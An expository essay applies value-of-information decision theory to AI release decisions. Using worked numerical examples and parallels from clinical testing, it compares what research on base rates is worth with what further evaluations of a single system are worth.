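# The value of learning about the prior versus learning about the AI system

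## What is a piece of information worth to a release decision?

Before a company releases a new AI system for general use, it has to judge from incomplete evidence whether the system is dangerous. Some of that evidence concerns AI systems in general, such as how often similar systems turn out to be dangerous. The rest concerns the system itself and comes mostly from evaluations, which are tests or audits that end in a flag (signs of danger) or a pass. Two people who disagree about a release may disagree about either kind of evidence. Money and staff time can go to research that narrows the dispute about AI systems in general or to further evaluations of the system being considered for release.

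Value-of-information analysis, a branch of decision theory, is a way to compare such investments. Statisticians developed it in the mid-twentieth century, and health economists now use it to decide which medical research to fund. The analyst estimates the value of a piece of information before anyone has it, by calculating how much it would reduce the decision-maker's expected loss. That value depends on the decision as much as on the information. Even a finding that settles a long scientific argument is worth nothing to a developer who would have acted the same way whatever the finding was.

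### The choice and its threshold

In the simplest case, a developer has one AI system, which is either safe or dangerous, and must choose whether to release or restrict it. Releasing a safe system or restricting a dangerous one is correct and incurs no loss. Restricting a safe system is an error with a loss of N, which covers the revenue and the benefits to users that the developer gave up. The other error, releasing a dangerous system, has a loss of D. In the running example, N is 1 and D is 19, so the unit of loss is one needless restriction.

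Write p for the probability that the system is dangerous. Then:

expected loss from releasing = p × D

expected loss from restricting = (1 − p) × N

Restricting is cheaper when (1 − p) × N is less than p × D. Collecting the terms in p turns this into N < p × (N + D), so the developer should restrict when

p > N / (N + D)

The right-hand side is the danger threshold, which is the cost of a needless restriction divided by the sum of the two error costs. With costs of 1 and 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so errors costing $10 million and $190 million give the same threshold.

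Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer proposed this rule in 1975 for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write that a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. With D in place of B and N in place of H, the two formulas are the same. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn that the formula assumes the probability is independent of the benefit and harm, and that it goes wrong when the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent is also part of the definition of the disease. The same problem can arise in a release decision. A developer who defines "dangerous" as "will cause serious harm once released" has already included the chance of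 harm in p, and must not include it again in D.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the same rule for AI systems in terms of odds, the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety. The developer should deploy only if the odds of danger are at most 1/L, where L is the loss from an unsafe deployment divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. If L is 19, the maximum odds are 1 to 19, which is the same 5% threshold as before. In one of Kaur's cases, a regulator considers an unsafe deployment a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, which puts the threshold just under 1%.

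Developers have more options than releasing or restricting a system. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access for trusted users, access through a public programming interface, and open weights, which anyone can download and modify. It multiplies the expected harm from AI by an exposure factor, set at 1 for the public interface, lower for gated access and possibly higher for open weights. In the two-action set-up, that factor would multiply D. If open weights doubled the exposure, D would rise to 38 and the threshold would fall to 1/39, about 2.6%, so a system with a 4% chance of being dangerous could be released through the public interface but not with open weights. None of the company thresholds for cyber risk that the paper compares is a probability. Google DeepMind's refers to additional expected harm at severe scale and OpenAI's to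 what a model can do, while Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no cyber threshold. The 5% threshold used here is an illustration, and no company has adopted it.

### How an evaluation moves the probability

The developer starts from a prior, the probability that the system is dangerous before its evaluation results are taken into account. The prior is usually set from a base rate, the share of systems in a stated class that are dangerous in the stated sense. If that share is uncertain, the prior is the mean of its probability distribution. In the running example, the prior is 7%. Releasing has an expected loss of 0.07 × 19 = 1.33. Restricting has an expected loss of 0.93 × 1 = 0.93, all of it from the 93% chance that the system is safe. The prior is above the threshold, so the developer restricts.

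Two numbers describe an evaluation. Its sensitivity is the chance that it flags a dangerous system, and its specificity is the chance that it passes a safe one. Together they fix the likelihood ratio of each result, which is how many times likelier the result is if the system is dangerous than if it is safe:

likelihood ratio of a flag = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

likelihood ratio of a pass = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

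Bayes' rule then takes its simplest form:

odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

A prior of 7% corresponds to odds of 0.07/0.93 = 0.0753. Suppose the developer can run a strong evaluation, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.1 = 8 and raises the odds to 0.602, a probability of 37.6%. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.9 = 0.222 and lowers the odds to 0.0167, a probability of 1.6%. A weak evaluation, with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 80%, changes the probability less. A flag multiplies the odds by 2.5, which raises the probability to 15.8%, and a pass multiplies them by 0.625, which lowers it to 4.5%.

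Weak evaluations are common. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes AI evaluations as partial evidence because they tend to cover narrow skills and establish only a lower bound on what a model can do.

The developer cannot expect even a good evaluation to be reassuring on average. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, show that the average of the probabilities an experiment might lead to, weighted by their chances, equals the prior. The strong evaluation has a 14.9% chance of a flag, which would raise the probability to 37.6%, and an 85.1% chance of a pass, which would lower it to 1.6%. The weighted average is 7%, the same as the prior. The developer can expect the probability to move, but the expected rises and falls cancel out. The evaluation's decision value comes entirely from movements that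 cross the threshold.

### Two measures of value

Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), gave the standard measures. The expected value of perfect information, or EVPI, is the decision value of learning an unknown exactly:

EVPI = lowest expected loss when acting now − expected loss when acting after learning the truth

Here the unknown is the system's state, dangerous or safe. A developer who knew the state would never make an error, so the second term is zero and EVPI on the system is the smaller of p × D and (1 − p) × N. At a prior of 7%, that is 0.93. It peaks at 0.95 when the prior equals the threshold and is lower on both sides, at 0.50 for a developer who thinks danger is as likely as not and 0.19 for one whose prior is 1%.

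EVPI is useful mainly as an upper limit on what an evaluation can be worth. No evaluation of this system can be worth more than 0.93, so a proposal that costs more than that needs no further study. Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio (2015), in *A Review of Methods for the Analysis of the Expected Value*, describe the same use in health economics, where perfect information is usually unattainable but its value still limits what further research can be worth. They add that the chance of being wrong is a poor guide on its own, because there is little point in agonising over a decision if getting it wrong would do little harm. When a problem has several unknowns, they call the value of learning only some of them the expected value of *partial* perfect information. The shorter name is fine as long as it is clear whether the unknown is the system's state or the base rate.

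For a test that can err, the measure is the expected value of sample information, or EVSI:

EVSI = lowest expected loss when acting now − the sum, over all possible results, of (chance of the result × lowest expected loss given that result)

Before running an evaluation, the developer works out the best action after each result it could give, averages the losses, and compares that average with the loss from acting immediately. *Value of Information* (2017), a paper on combining evidence from several sources, then subtracts the cost of collecting the data from the reduction in average loss, measured in the same units, to get the net benefit. An evaluation is worth running only if its net benefit is positive.

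Ronald Howard's 1966 paper "Information Value Theory" distinguished this kind of value from information as engineers measure it. Claude Shannon's theory of communication measures the information in a message by probabilities alone, so two equally improbable messages carry equal information, whatever their consequences. Howard argued that no such measure could show how much an uncertainty matters to a decision-maker, since that also depends on the consequences.

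### The two evaluations worked through

Suppose 1,000 systems each have a 7% prior probability of being dangerous, and that 70 of them are dangerous and 930 are safe. With no evaluation, the developer restricts them all and loses one unit for each safe system, or 930 units in total.

The strong evaluation flags 56 of the dangerous systems (80%) and misses 14. It passes 837 of the safe ones (90%) and wrongly flags 93. The weak evaluation flags 35 of the dangerous systems and misses 35. It passes 744 of the safe ones and wrongly flags 186. Each restricted safe system counts as a loss of 1, and each released dangerous system counts as a loss of 19.

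| Per 1,000 systems | Strong: flag | Strong: pass | Weak: flag | Weak: pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems | 56 | 14 | 35 | 35 |
| Safe systems | 93 | 837 | 186 | 744 |
| Probability of danger | 37.6% | 1.6% | 15.8% | 4.5% |
| Loss from restricting the group | 93 | 837 | 186 | 744 |
| Loss from releasing the group | 1,064 | 266 | 665 | 665 |
| Cheaper action | restrict | release | restrict | release |

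With the strong evaluation, the developer restricts the flagged systems and releases the rest. The total loss is 93 + 266 = 359, compared with 930 without the evaluation. This saves 571 per 1,000 systems, so the EVSI is 0.571 per system, a little over 60% of the value of perfect information. Restricting the flagged systems is right even though 93 of the 149 are safe, because a 37.6% chance of danger is far above the 5% threshold.

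With the weak evaluation, the same policy loses 186 + 665 = 851. This saves 79 per 1,000 systems, so the EVSI is 0.079. If a needless restriction costs $10 million, the developer should pay up to $5.71 million for the strong evaluation and up to $790,000 for the weak one.

The strong evaluation saves about seven times as much as the weak one, mostly because it passes fewer dangerous systems. Without an evaluation, the developer would restrict every system, so a flag changes nothing and only a pass can produce a saving. The saving per 1,000 systems is the number of safe systems released minus the damage from the dangerous ones released with them, each of which counts as 19. That is 837 − 266 = 571 for the strong evaluation and 744 − 665 = 79 for the weak. Ten more percentage points of specificity would release another 93 safe systems, a gain of 93. Ten more points of sensitivity would catch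 another 7 dangerous ones, a gain of 133. The strong evaluation is 10 points better on specificity and 30 points better on sensitivity, so specificity accounts for 93 of its advantage and sensitivity for 399.

### Information that changes nothing

If the weak evaluation were slightly weaker, with a sensitivity of 40% and the same specificity of 80%, a pass would lower the probability of danger from 7% to 5.3%. The developer would learn something about the system, but the evaluation would have no value, because 5.3% is still above the threshold and the developer would restrict after either a pass or a flag. More generally, Hammitt and Shlyakhter say that the value of information depends on the probability that it changes the decision and on how much better the new decision is, so the value is zero if either is zero.

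Real test sets can be too small for any result to change the decision. Kaur considers a run of 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public set called AdvBench, in which the system gives no harmful answers. Suppose a dangerous system would answer one such prompt in 1,000 harmfully and a safe one only one in 2,000. The clean run then has a likelihood ratio of 0.77. In the running example, this lowers the probability that the system is dangerous from 7% to 5.5%, and the developer still restricts. Since a clean run is the most favourable result the test can give, no result could have changed the decision. Kaur's formula also gives the likelihood ratio needed to change it, which is 1 divided by the product of L and the prior odds. Here that is 0.70, which would take about 715 clean prompts on the same assumptions.

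The value of an evaluation therefore depends on its user's prior. With these costs, the weak evaluation can change the decision only for priors between about 2.1% and 7.8%. Below that range the developer releases even after a flag, and above it the developer restricts even after a pass. The range for the strong evaluation is about 0.7% to 19%. A developer whose prior was 8%, one point higher than in the example, would gain nothing from the weak evaluation. A developer whose prior was 3% would release by default, so only a flag would change the decision.

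### Good's theorem

For an ordinary Bayesian, a free evaluation can be worthless, but its expected value is never negative. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent who looks at the evidence before choosing has an expected utility at least as high as one who chooses at once. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the problem Good was answering to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who asked why anyone should prefer to act on a probability based on a great deal of evidence when one based on little can be just as correct relative to that evidence. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in a note that stayed unpublished in his lifetime, Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931, and L. J. Savage had given his own proof in 1954.

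The table of losses above shows why the strong evaluation cannot leave the developer worse off. Without it, the developer must choose one action for all 1,000 systems, so the total loss is the sum of a row, either 93 + 837 = 930 for restricting or 1,064 + 266 = 1,330 for releasing. With the evaluation, the developer can choose separately in each column, which reduces the loss to 93 + 266 = 359. The sum of the smallest entries in each column can never exceed the smallest row total, because the developer can always pick the same row in both columns. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares this to a government that may set a different tax regime in each American state. The government can always impose the best national regime everywhere, so the extra freedom cannot leave it worse off. The gain is strictly positive unless a single action is best whatever the result, as with the 40% evaluation.

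The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and revises beliefs by Bayes' rule, and that making the observation does not itself affect the events on which the outcome depends. Even under these assumptions there are disputed exceptions, some of which Ahmed and Salow defend. The agent must also put the result to its best use. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of a signal on that condition, so a developer who misreads a pass, or gives it too much weight, can do worse than the formula implies. Ahmed and Salow also point out that free information must take no time and forgo no opportunity, as well as cost no money. If a release slips by a month while the evaluators finish their work, the loss from that delay must be subtracted from the 0.571.

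## What does it mean to learn about the prior?

The developer in the running example has taken the prior of 7% as given and looked for evidence about the system. The developer could also investigate the 7% itself. It comes from a base rate, and if nobody is sure what share of similar systems are dangerous, learning more about that share might change the release decision. But a probability already expresses uncertainty, so it is not obvious what it means to be unsure of one.

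### Being unsure of a probability

*Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (Pearl, 2013, originally 1987) compares an ordinary coin with one made in a dishonest gambler's basement. Most people would give either coin a 50% chance of landing heads, but they would be less sure about the gambler's. Pearl supposes an 80% chance that the gambler's coin is fair, a 10% chance that it favours heads at 60% and a 10% chance that it favours tails at 60%. The average chance of heads is still 50%. Following the statistician Bruno de Finetti, Pearl says that people are unsure of a probability when they know of contingencies that are fairly likely to hold and would change it substantially if they did. People know of such contingencies for the gambler's coin but of none worth considering for the ordinary one.

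This account needs only one kind of probability. In the modern notation of *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019), an uncertain probability is a conditional expectation, which takes a different value under each contingency.

*Uncertainty about Probability* (Howard, 1988) describes being unsure of a probability as being unsure of a "definitive number", the number you would adopt as your probability if you knew it. In a release decision, the definitive number is the base rate. A developer who learned that exactly 13% of systems in the class are dangerous, and knew of nothing that set this system apart, would adopt 13% as the probability that it is dangerous.

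Suppose the developer thinks the base rate is either 1% or 13%, with equal probability. The prior is the mean, 7%. Howard shows that logical consistency requires using the mean rather than the median, which some people had suggested. The choice matters if, for example, the developer gives a 60% chance to a base rate of 1% and a 40% chance to one of 16%. The mean is still 7%, but the median is 1%. A developer who used the median would release the system, with an expected loss of 1.33, compared with 0.93 for restricting it.

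### Deciding with no time to learn

If the developer has to make a final decision today, the spread around the mean makes no difference. At a base rate of b, releasing has an expected loss of 19b and restricting has an expected loss of 1 − b. Both losses are linear in b, so averaging either one over several values of b gives the loss at their mean. Releasing, for instance, loses 0.19 if the base rate is 1% and 2.47 if it is 13%. The average is 1.33, the same as for a base rate known to be 7%. Howard therefore holds that anyone deciding without further information should use only the mean. The philosopher Henry Kyburg similarly argues in *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013) that weighing several candidate probabilities leads to the same advice as using a single one only if that one equals their expected value.

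In *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?*, Cox, Brown and Pollock (2008) used this reasoning against a common practice in risk analysis, which official guidance in fields from terrorism to public health encourages: quantifying and displaying how unsure analysts are of their probabilities. They argue that this often has no decision value, and that it is not worth doing when final action must rest on the information available now. The developer would restrict the system whether a risk report put the chance of danger at "7%" or at "7%, but possibly 1% or 13%".

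The uncertainty can still be useful for other purposes, such as deciding whether to collect more data. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on medical prediction models, gives the example of a statistician choosing between two bus routes. The statistician should take the route that looks better on current data, even if there is little of it, but might record more journey times before the next trip.

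Mosleh and Bier (1996) had already identified a limit to Cox and colleagues' argument. In *Uncertainty about probability*, they show that uncertainty about a probability can matter to a decision whenever the expected value of the outcome is nonlinear in that probability. The expected value is linear with one system and fixed costs, but Myers (1993) gives a nonlinear case in *The Need for Second-order Probability Distributions Under Repeated Trials*. A language program applies a set of rules 100 times, gaining a point for each success and losing one for each failure. One set of rules succeeds half the time. Another is equally likely to have a success rate of 25% or 75%, and the rate stays fixed throughout the run. Both have an expected score of zero, but the 50% set usually finishes near zero, while the uncertain set usually finishes near −50 or +50. If a score of −30 or worse were ruinous,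 the uncertain set would be ruinous in about half of all runs and the 50% set in fewer than one in 500. Myers agrees that the mean success rate is enough for a single trial.

Howard also analyzes repeated trials. The probability of r occurrences in n similar trials depends on the first n moments of the definitive number's distribution (the averages of the number, its square and so on up to its nth power). In Howard's example of nuclear power, the failure of one plant can considerably raise the probability that a second will fail. This kind of correlation becomes important once a developer has many AI systems to judge.

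### Deciding after learning the base rate

Even with one system and fixed costs, the spread matters if the developer can learn more before acting. A developer who knows the base rate can choose whichever action is cheaper at that rate:

| Base rate | Chance | Loss from releasing | Loss from restricting | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 0.19 | 0.99 | release |
| 13% | 50% | 2.47 | 0.87 | restrict |
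| Unknown, mean 7% | – | 1.33 | 0.93 | restrict |

The average loss after learning the base rate is (0.19 + 0.87)/2 = 0.53. Without learning it, the developer restricts and loses 0.93. EVPI on the base rate is therefore 0.93 − 0.53 = 0.40, or $4 million if a needless restriction costs $10 million. All of the value comes from the half of cases in which the base rate is 1%, where the developer releases a system it would otherwise have restricted and lowers the expected loss by 0.80.

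This is also a case of Mosleh and Bier's nonlinearity. Each action's loss is linear in the base rate, but the loss from whichever action has the lower loss rises up to the 5% threshold and falls after it. This bend gives the information its value. If the two possible base rates were 6% and 8%, the mean would still be 7%, but both would be above the threshold, so learning which was true would have no value. If they were 0% and 14%, the value would be 0.50.

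Health economists make the same calculation. *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research* describes a programme that should avert 1,868 disability-adjusted life years, a measure of healthy life lost to illness and early death. The same money spent elsewhere would avert 1,500. On current evidence, the programme should go ahead. More research would change that decision only if it showed that the programme's effect was below a trigger point. Weighted by the probability of that result, the value of the research is 59 life years, or at most $17,800. The paper suggests that such research may not be a high priority.

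Sometimes the developer can learn by waiting. Heckerman and Jimison (2013) borrow an example from de Finetti in *A Perspective on Confidence and Its Use in Focusing Attention*, which also dates from 1987. A bettor wins $5,000 if a football team wins and pays $5,000 if it loses. The team's chance of winning depends on whether the league suspends a star player, whether the field is dry and whether the players will get a bonus. It averages 53%, so the bet is worth $300. By kick-off the bettor will know all three facts. The worst combination has a 14% chance of occurring, and it gives the team only a 40% chance of winning and the bet an expected loss of $1,000. Being able to wait, and to decline the bet in that case, is worth 14% of $1,000, or $140.

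Waiting for more information is not always worthwhile. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes a model of technology adoption in which each round of information gathering has a fixed cost. The decision-maker adopts the technology if its expected benefit is above an upper threshold, rejects it if the benefit is below a lower threshold, and gathers more information if it is in between.

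A developer may also be able to change course after acting. *Decision Flexibility* (Chávez and Shachter, 2013) studies choices that a decision-maker can revise when new information arrives, and finds that the most flexible option does not always have the highest expected utility. A developer that restricts a system for six months can still release it once the base rate is clearer, but one that publishes the weights cannot later restrict the system, since nobody can recall the copies. The argument of Cox and colleagues requires the action to be final, and many restrictions are reversible.

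### Why the system's state is worth at least as much

The EVPI for the system's state was 0.93, more than twice the 0.40 for the base rate. Howard's paper includes the general result that learning whether the event will occur must be worth at least as much as learning the definitive number. To prove this for a release decision, let V(state) be the value of learning the system's state, V(rate) the value of learning the base rate, and V(both) the value of learning both.

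V(both) = V(state)

The losses depend only on the action and on whether this system is dangerous. Once the developer knows whether the system is dangerous, the base rate can't change the best action or its loss.

V(both) ≥ V(rate)

By Good's theorem, a developer who already knows the base rate cannot be worse off, in expectation, for learning the state as well.

Together, these give:

V(state) ≥ V(rate)

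In the example, the difference is 0.53, which is the loss that remains when the developer knows only the base rate. Some loss remains because the developer would release a system with a 1% chance of being dangerous if the base rate were 1%, and would restrict a system that is probably safe if it were 13%. Learning the base rate is worth as much as learning the system's state only if every possible base rate is 0% or 100%. If the developer thought there was a 7% chance that every system in the class was dangerous and a 93% chance that none was, learning the base rate would reveal the system's state and be worth the full 0.93. Testing a theory that a training method always produces dangerous systems, or never does, is therefore worth more than testing one that would move the base rate by a few points.

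The proof compares perfect information about the prior with perfect information about the system, but no evaluation reveals a system's state with certainty. The proof also covers only one decision. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) shows that the same information gains value when a decision-maker has another, separate decision to make. This matters for base rates because a developer can use one again for every system in the class.

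### Prior research and evaluation

Pearl's treatment of contingencies suggests how to distinguish research on the prior from evaluation of the AI system. A contingency comes before the event and influences it, so a consequence of the event doesn't count, however informative it is. If a hidden bell rings whenever a coin lands heads, hearing it tells you the result, but knowing that the bell exists doesn't make you less sure that the probability of heads is 50%. In Pearl's version of the football example, the player's suspension is a contingency. A phone call from the bettor's brother, who has agreed to ring if the team wins, is a consequence. When two hours pass without a call, the probability of a win falls from 56% to 30%. An evaluation result is like the missing call, because it depends on the state of this particular system, whereas research on the base rate is more like news of the suspension.

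The boundary between learning about the prior and learning about the system depends on how narrowly the developer defines the class. Pearl points out that someone who modelled all the physics of a coin toss would rarely need intermediate probabilities, because each set of starting conditions would make heads almost certain or almost impossible. Similarly, the base rate for all large language models is a broad fact about the field, but narrowing the class to models with the same design, data and training makes it close to a fact about one system. De Finetti warned that a clever choice of contingencies can produce any spread around the same mean, so saying that the base rate is uncertain means little without specifying the class.

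### Counting cases

The most direct way to learn a base rate is to count how many past systems in the class were dangerous. Suppose investigators can do this without error. If they examine five systems and find all of them safe, the 1% hypothesis becomes more likely and the developer's probability falls from 7% to 5.1%. That is still above the threshold, and any other result would raise the probability, so a study of five cases is worth nothing to this developer. Ten safe cases would lower the probability to 3.6%, and the developer would release. A study of ten cases has an expected value of 0.16, about two-fifths of the value of knowing the base rate exactly.

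These figures depend on the developer's equal odds between 1% and 13%, and some analysts will not supply such odds. *Deriving a Deployment Threshold for Benefit and Harm in Clinical AI* (2026) puts no monetary value on perfect information about prevalence because no empirical distribution for it is available. It recommends measuring the local response rate where it is uncertain, and treats doubts about the screening test as a separate engineering or validation problem. Howard's method can still produce a number, because the distribution describes the developer's own state of information, but the number's reliability depends on the developer's judgement.

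### Examining arguments

Much of the dispute about dangerous AI concerns theory, such as whether a given training method tends to produce systems that pursue the wrong goals. Someone who works through a theoretical argument may change their mind without observing anything new. The standard theory has trouble accounting for this, because its ideal reasoner has already drawn every conclusion from what they know. Mosleh and Bier distinguish uncertainty about the events on which a probability depends, which fits the subjective theory of probability, from "cognitive imprecision", which does not appear to fit that theory's axioms.

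Matheson (1968), in *The Economic Value of Analysis and Computation*, offers a practical way round the problem by valuing further analysis as if it were an experiment. The analyst sets out the main decision, treats each proposed calculation as a source of information about the decision's uncertain quantities, and selects the most economical one. Heckerman and Jimison apply the same idea to hard thinking. The decision-maker imagines finishing the analysis, gives a rough distribution for the probability they would then hold, and calculates the value of learning that number in advance. In the football example, the bettor thinks an hour's analysis would probably leave the chance of a win somewhere between 50% and 60%. The hour costs about $50 and is worth about $150, so the bettor should do the analysis.

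The release decision works the same way. Suppose the developer expects that after a month spent on a theoretical argument, its probability would be either 3% or 11%, equally likely. At 3% the developer would release and lose 0.57, and at 11% it would restrict and lose 0.89. The average loss is 0.73, so the month is worth 0.20 before its costs. That is half the value of knowing the base rate, because the argument would leave some of the uncertainty.

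Heckerman and Jimison add that analysis has no value to a decision if it changes the probability only after the decision is made. A research programme that settles the argument in two years has no value to a final release decision next month, though it may help with later ones. They also note that estimating the value of an analysis is itself an analysis, which risks a regress. People usually have to make do with rough estimates, and Heckerman and Jimison leave it to empirical studies to show whether people can make them well enough.

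### Consulting other people

Asking others can take less work than counting or analysis. Hammitt and Shlyakhter treat eliciting expert opinion as a form of data collection, alongside measurement. The mathematics in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* supports this. It represents a piece of information by the beliefs it might lead to and the probability of each, so a case count, a theoretical argument and a colleague's opinion have equal decision value if they would lead to the same beliefs with the same probabilities.

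Pearl's bettor can call a member of the committee that will decide on the suspension, and can also call the weather bureau. The committee member assures the bettor that the star will play, and the bureau says a wet field is likely. The probability of a win rises only from 53% to 56%, but its standard deviation shrinks from 7.8 points to 6.3. Both sources are useful because they know something that the bettor does not. A developer who consults ten experts likewise has to ask what they know that the developer does not. If one expert has examined incidents that the developer has never seen, that expert's opinion should change the developer's prior. If all ten rely on a single published argument, the last nine opinions add little to the first, and a developer who has already read the argument learns mainly how persuasive other people find it.

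## For one system, is the base rate or another evaluation worth more?

The proof that knowing a system's state is worth at least as much as knowing the base rate assumes that the developer learns the state exactly. Real evaluations are sometimes wrong, so either kind of information can be worth more. In the running example, at a prior of 7%, knowing the base rate exactly is worth about five times as much as the weak evaluation but less than the strong one.

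| What the developer learns | Expected loss afterwards | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.93 | – |
| Result of the weak evaluation | 0.851 | 0.079 |
| State of ten past systems | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| Base rate, exactly | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Result of the strong evaluation | 0.359 | 0.571 |
| State of this system, exactly | 0 | 0.93 |

The count of ten past systems is worth twice as much as the weak evaluation, even though the count leaves the base rate uncertain. So learning about the base rate can be worth more than the weak evaluation even without learning it perfectly.

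How accurate would an evaluation have to be to match the base rate? At a prior of 7%, a developer who acts on the result gains from the safe systems that pass and loses from the dangerous ones:

value = 0.93 × specificity − 1.33 × (1 − sensitivity)

This equals 0.40 when the specificity is 90% and the sensitivity is about 67%, or when the specificity is 80% and the sensitivity is about 74%. Medical screening programmes can set targets in the same way. The UK National Screening Committee's guidance, *Disease clinical effectiveness and cost effectiveness modelling*, suggests modelling the consequences of screening to find the lowest acceptable sensitivity and specificity, then designing the accuracy study around those figures.

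The ranking also depends on what each kind of information costs. Suppose again that a needless restriction costs $10 million. If the strong evaluation costs $3 million, its net benefit is $2.71 million. Research that settled the base rate for $1 million would have a net benefit of $3 million, so it would be the better purchase even though the evaluation is worth more before costs.

### The range of priors in which an evaluation matters

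The weak evaluation would be worth 0.285 to a developer with a prior of 5%, more than three times its value at a prior of 7%.

Outside a certain range of priors, neither a flag nor a pass changes the decision. The limits of that range follow from Bayes' rule. A developer whose prior is below the threshold releases by default, and a flag changes that only if

prior odds × likelihood ratio of a flag > threshold odds

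A developer whose prior is above the threshold restricts by default, and a pass changes that only if

prior odds × likelihood ratio of a pass < threshold odds

Rearranging the two conditions gives the range in which the evaluation matters:

threshold odds / likelihood ratio of a flag < prior odds < threshold odds / likelihood ratio of a pass

A 5% threshold corresponds to odds of 1/19, or 0.0526. The strong evaluation has likelihood ratios of 8 and 0.222, so its result can move the probability across the threshold only if the prior odds are between 0.0066 and 0.237, which means a prior between about 0.65% and 19.1%. The weak evaluation has likelihood ratios of 2.5 and 0.625, so its range is 2.1% to 7.8%.

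Pauker and Kassirer proposed the treatment threshold in 1975 and introduced these two limits in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They called the lower limit the testing threshold and the upper one the test-treatment threshold. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the range, and should treat without testing above it.

The same test can be useful over very different ranges of probability for different patients. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, report such ranges for a rapid molecular test for tuberculosis in hospital patients with HIV. The ranges come from a study that inferred treatment thresholds from doctors' choices in hypothetical cases. For a stable patient, the treatment threshold was 79.6%, and the test was useful when the probability of tuberculosis was between 8.2% and 97%.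 For an unstable patient, who might not survive a missed diagnosis, the threshold was 3.4% and the range was 0.08% to 23%. A doctor who puts the chance of tuberculosis at 50% should therefore test the stable patient but treat the unstable one without waiting for a test.

The threshold determines where the range lies, and the test's accuracy determines its width. The odds at the upper limit divided by the odds at the lower limit equal the likelihood ratio of a flag divided by that of a pass, which is 36 for the strong evaluation and 4 for the weak one. Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013), in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, call this number the test's odds ratio and add that the cost or risk of testing narrows the range from both ends.

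Within its range, an evaluation is worth most to a developer whose prior equals the threshold:

| Prior | Value of the weak evaluation | Value of the strong evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.053 |
| 3% | 0.091 | 0.359 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 0.665 |
| 7% | 0.079 | 0.571 |
| 13% | 0 | 0.289 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 |

If each evaluation costs 0.1, or $1 million, the strong one is worth buying for priors between 1.3% and 17.0%, and the weak one for priors between 3.1% and 6.8%. At that price, the developer in the running example should skip the weak evaluation. If the weak evaluation cost more than 0.285, no developer with these error costs should buy it, whatever their prior.

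Bisoffi and colleagues worked out the limits for a rapid malaria test in rural Burkina Faso, where nurses had previously treated feverish patients for malaria without testing them. Malaria causes far more fevers in the rainy season than in the dry one, and it is far more dangerous to children under five than to older patients. Counting only deaths from the disease and from the treatment, they found:

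| Patients with fever | Share caused by malaria | Range in which the test matters | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under five, dry season | 3.2% | 0.08% to 3.1% | treat without testing |
| Under five, rainy season | 63.1% | 0.2% to 3.2% | treat without testing |
| Five and over, dry season | 1.7% | 1.8% to 89.9% | neither test nor treat |
| Five and over, rainy season | 25.1% | 3% to 60.9% | test |

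The test could usefully change treatment in only one of the four groups, and a nurse needs each group's base rate to know which one. In the two dry-season groups, the base rate is outside the range by only a tenth of a percentage point, so a slightly different estimate would have reversed the advice. When Bisoffi and colleagues included costs, testing was no longer worthwhile even for older patients in the rainy season, because the test cost €0.71 and would have needed to cost less than €0.64.

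These limits assume that the test's sensitivity and specificity are fixed. But many tests produce a score, and the user chooses the cut-off at which a result counts as positive. *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that the best cut-off depends on the prior, and that holding it fixed makes the range look too narrow. Suppose the weak evaluation produces a score, and a lower cut-off would raise its sensitivity from 50% to 80% but reduce its specificity from 80% to 50%. The upper limit of its range would rise from 7.8% to 11.6%. At a prior of 7%, its value would rise from 0.079 to 0.199, because a developer who restricts by default benefits from a pass that is rarer but more trustworthy. That is only half the value of knowing the base rate, but more than the value of the count of ten past systems. A developer should therefore check whether a different cut-off would help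 before giving up on a weak evaluation.

### When one makes the other unnecessary

A developer who can do both base-rate research and an evaluation should not add their separate values. Suppose the developer has run the strong evaluation and then learns the base rate. After a flag, the chance of danger is 7.5% if the base rate is 1% and 54% if it is 13%, both above the 5% threshold. After a pass, the chance is 0.2% or 3.2%, both below the threshold. The developer restricts after a flag and releases after a pass whatever the base rate is, so learning the base rate adds no value. Together the two are worth 0.571, the same as the evaluation alone.

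Knowing the base rate makes the weak evaluation unnecessary. If the base rate is 1%, a flag raises the probability of danger only to 2.5%, so the developer still releases the system. If it is 13%, a pass lowers the probability only to 8.5%, so the developer still restricts it. The base rate and the evaluation together are therefore worth 0.40, the same as the base rate alone.

Economists call two pieces of information substitutes when having one makes the other less valuable. In odds, a base rate of 13% is about 15 times as high as one of 1%. The upper limit of the strong evaluation's range is 36 times its lower limit, so the range is wide enough to contain both base rates. The weak evaluation's upper limit is only 4 times its lower limit, and its range lies between the two base rates.

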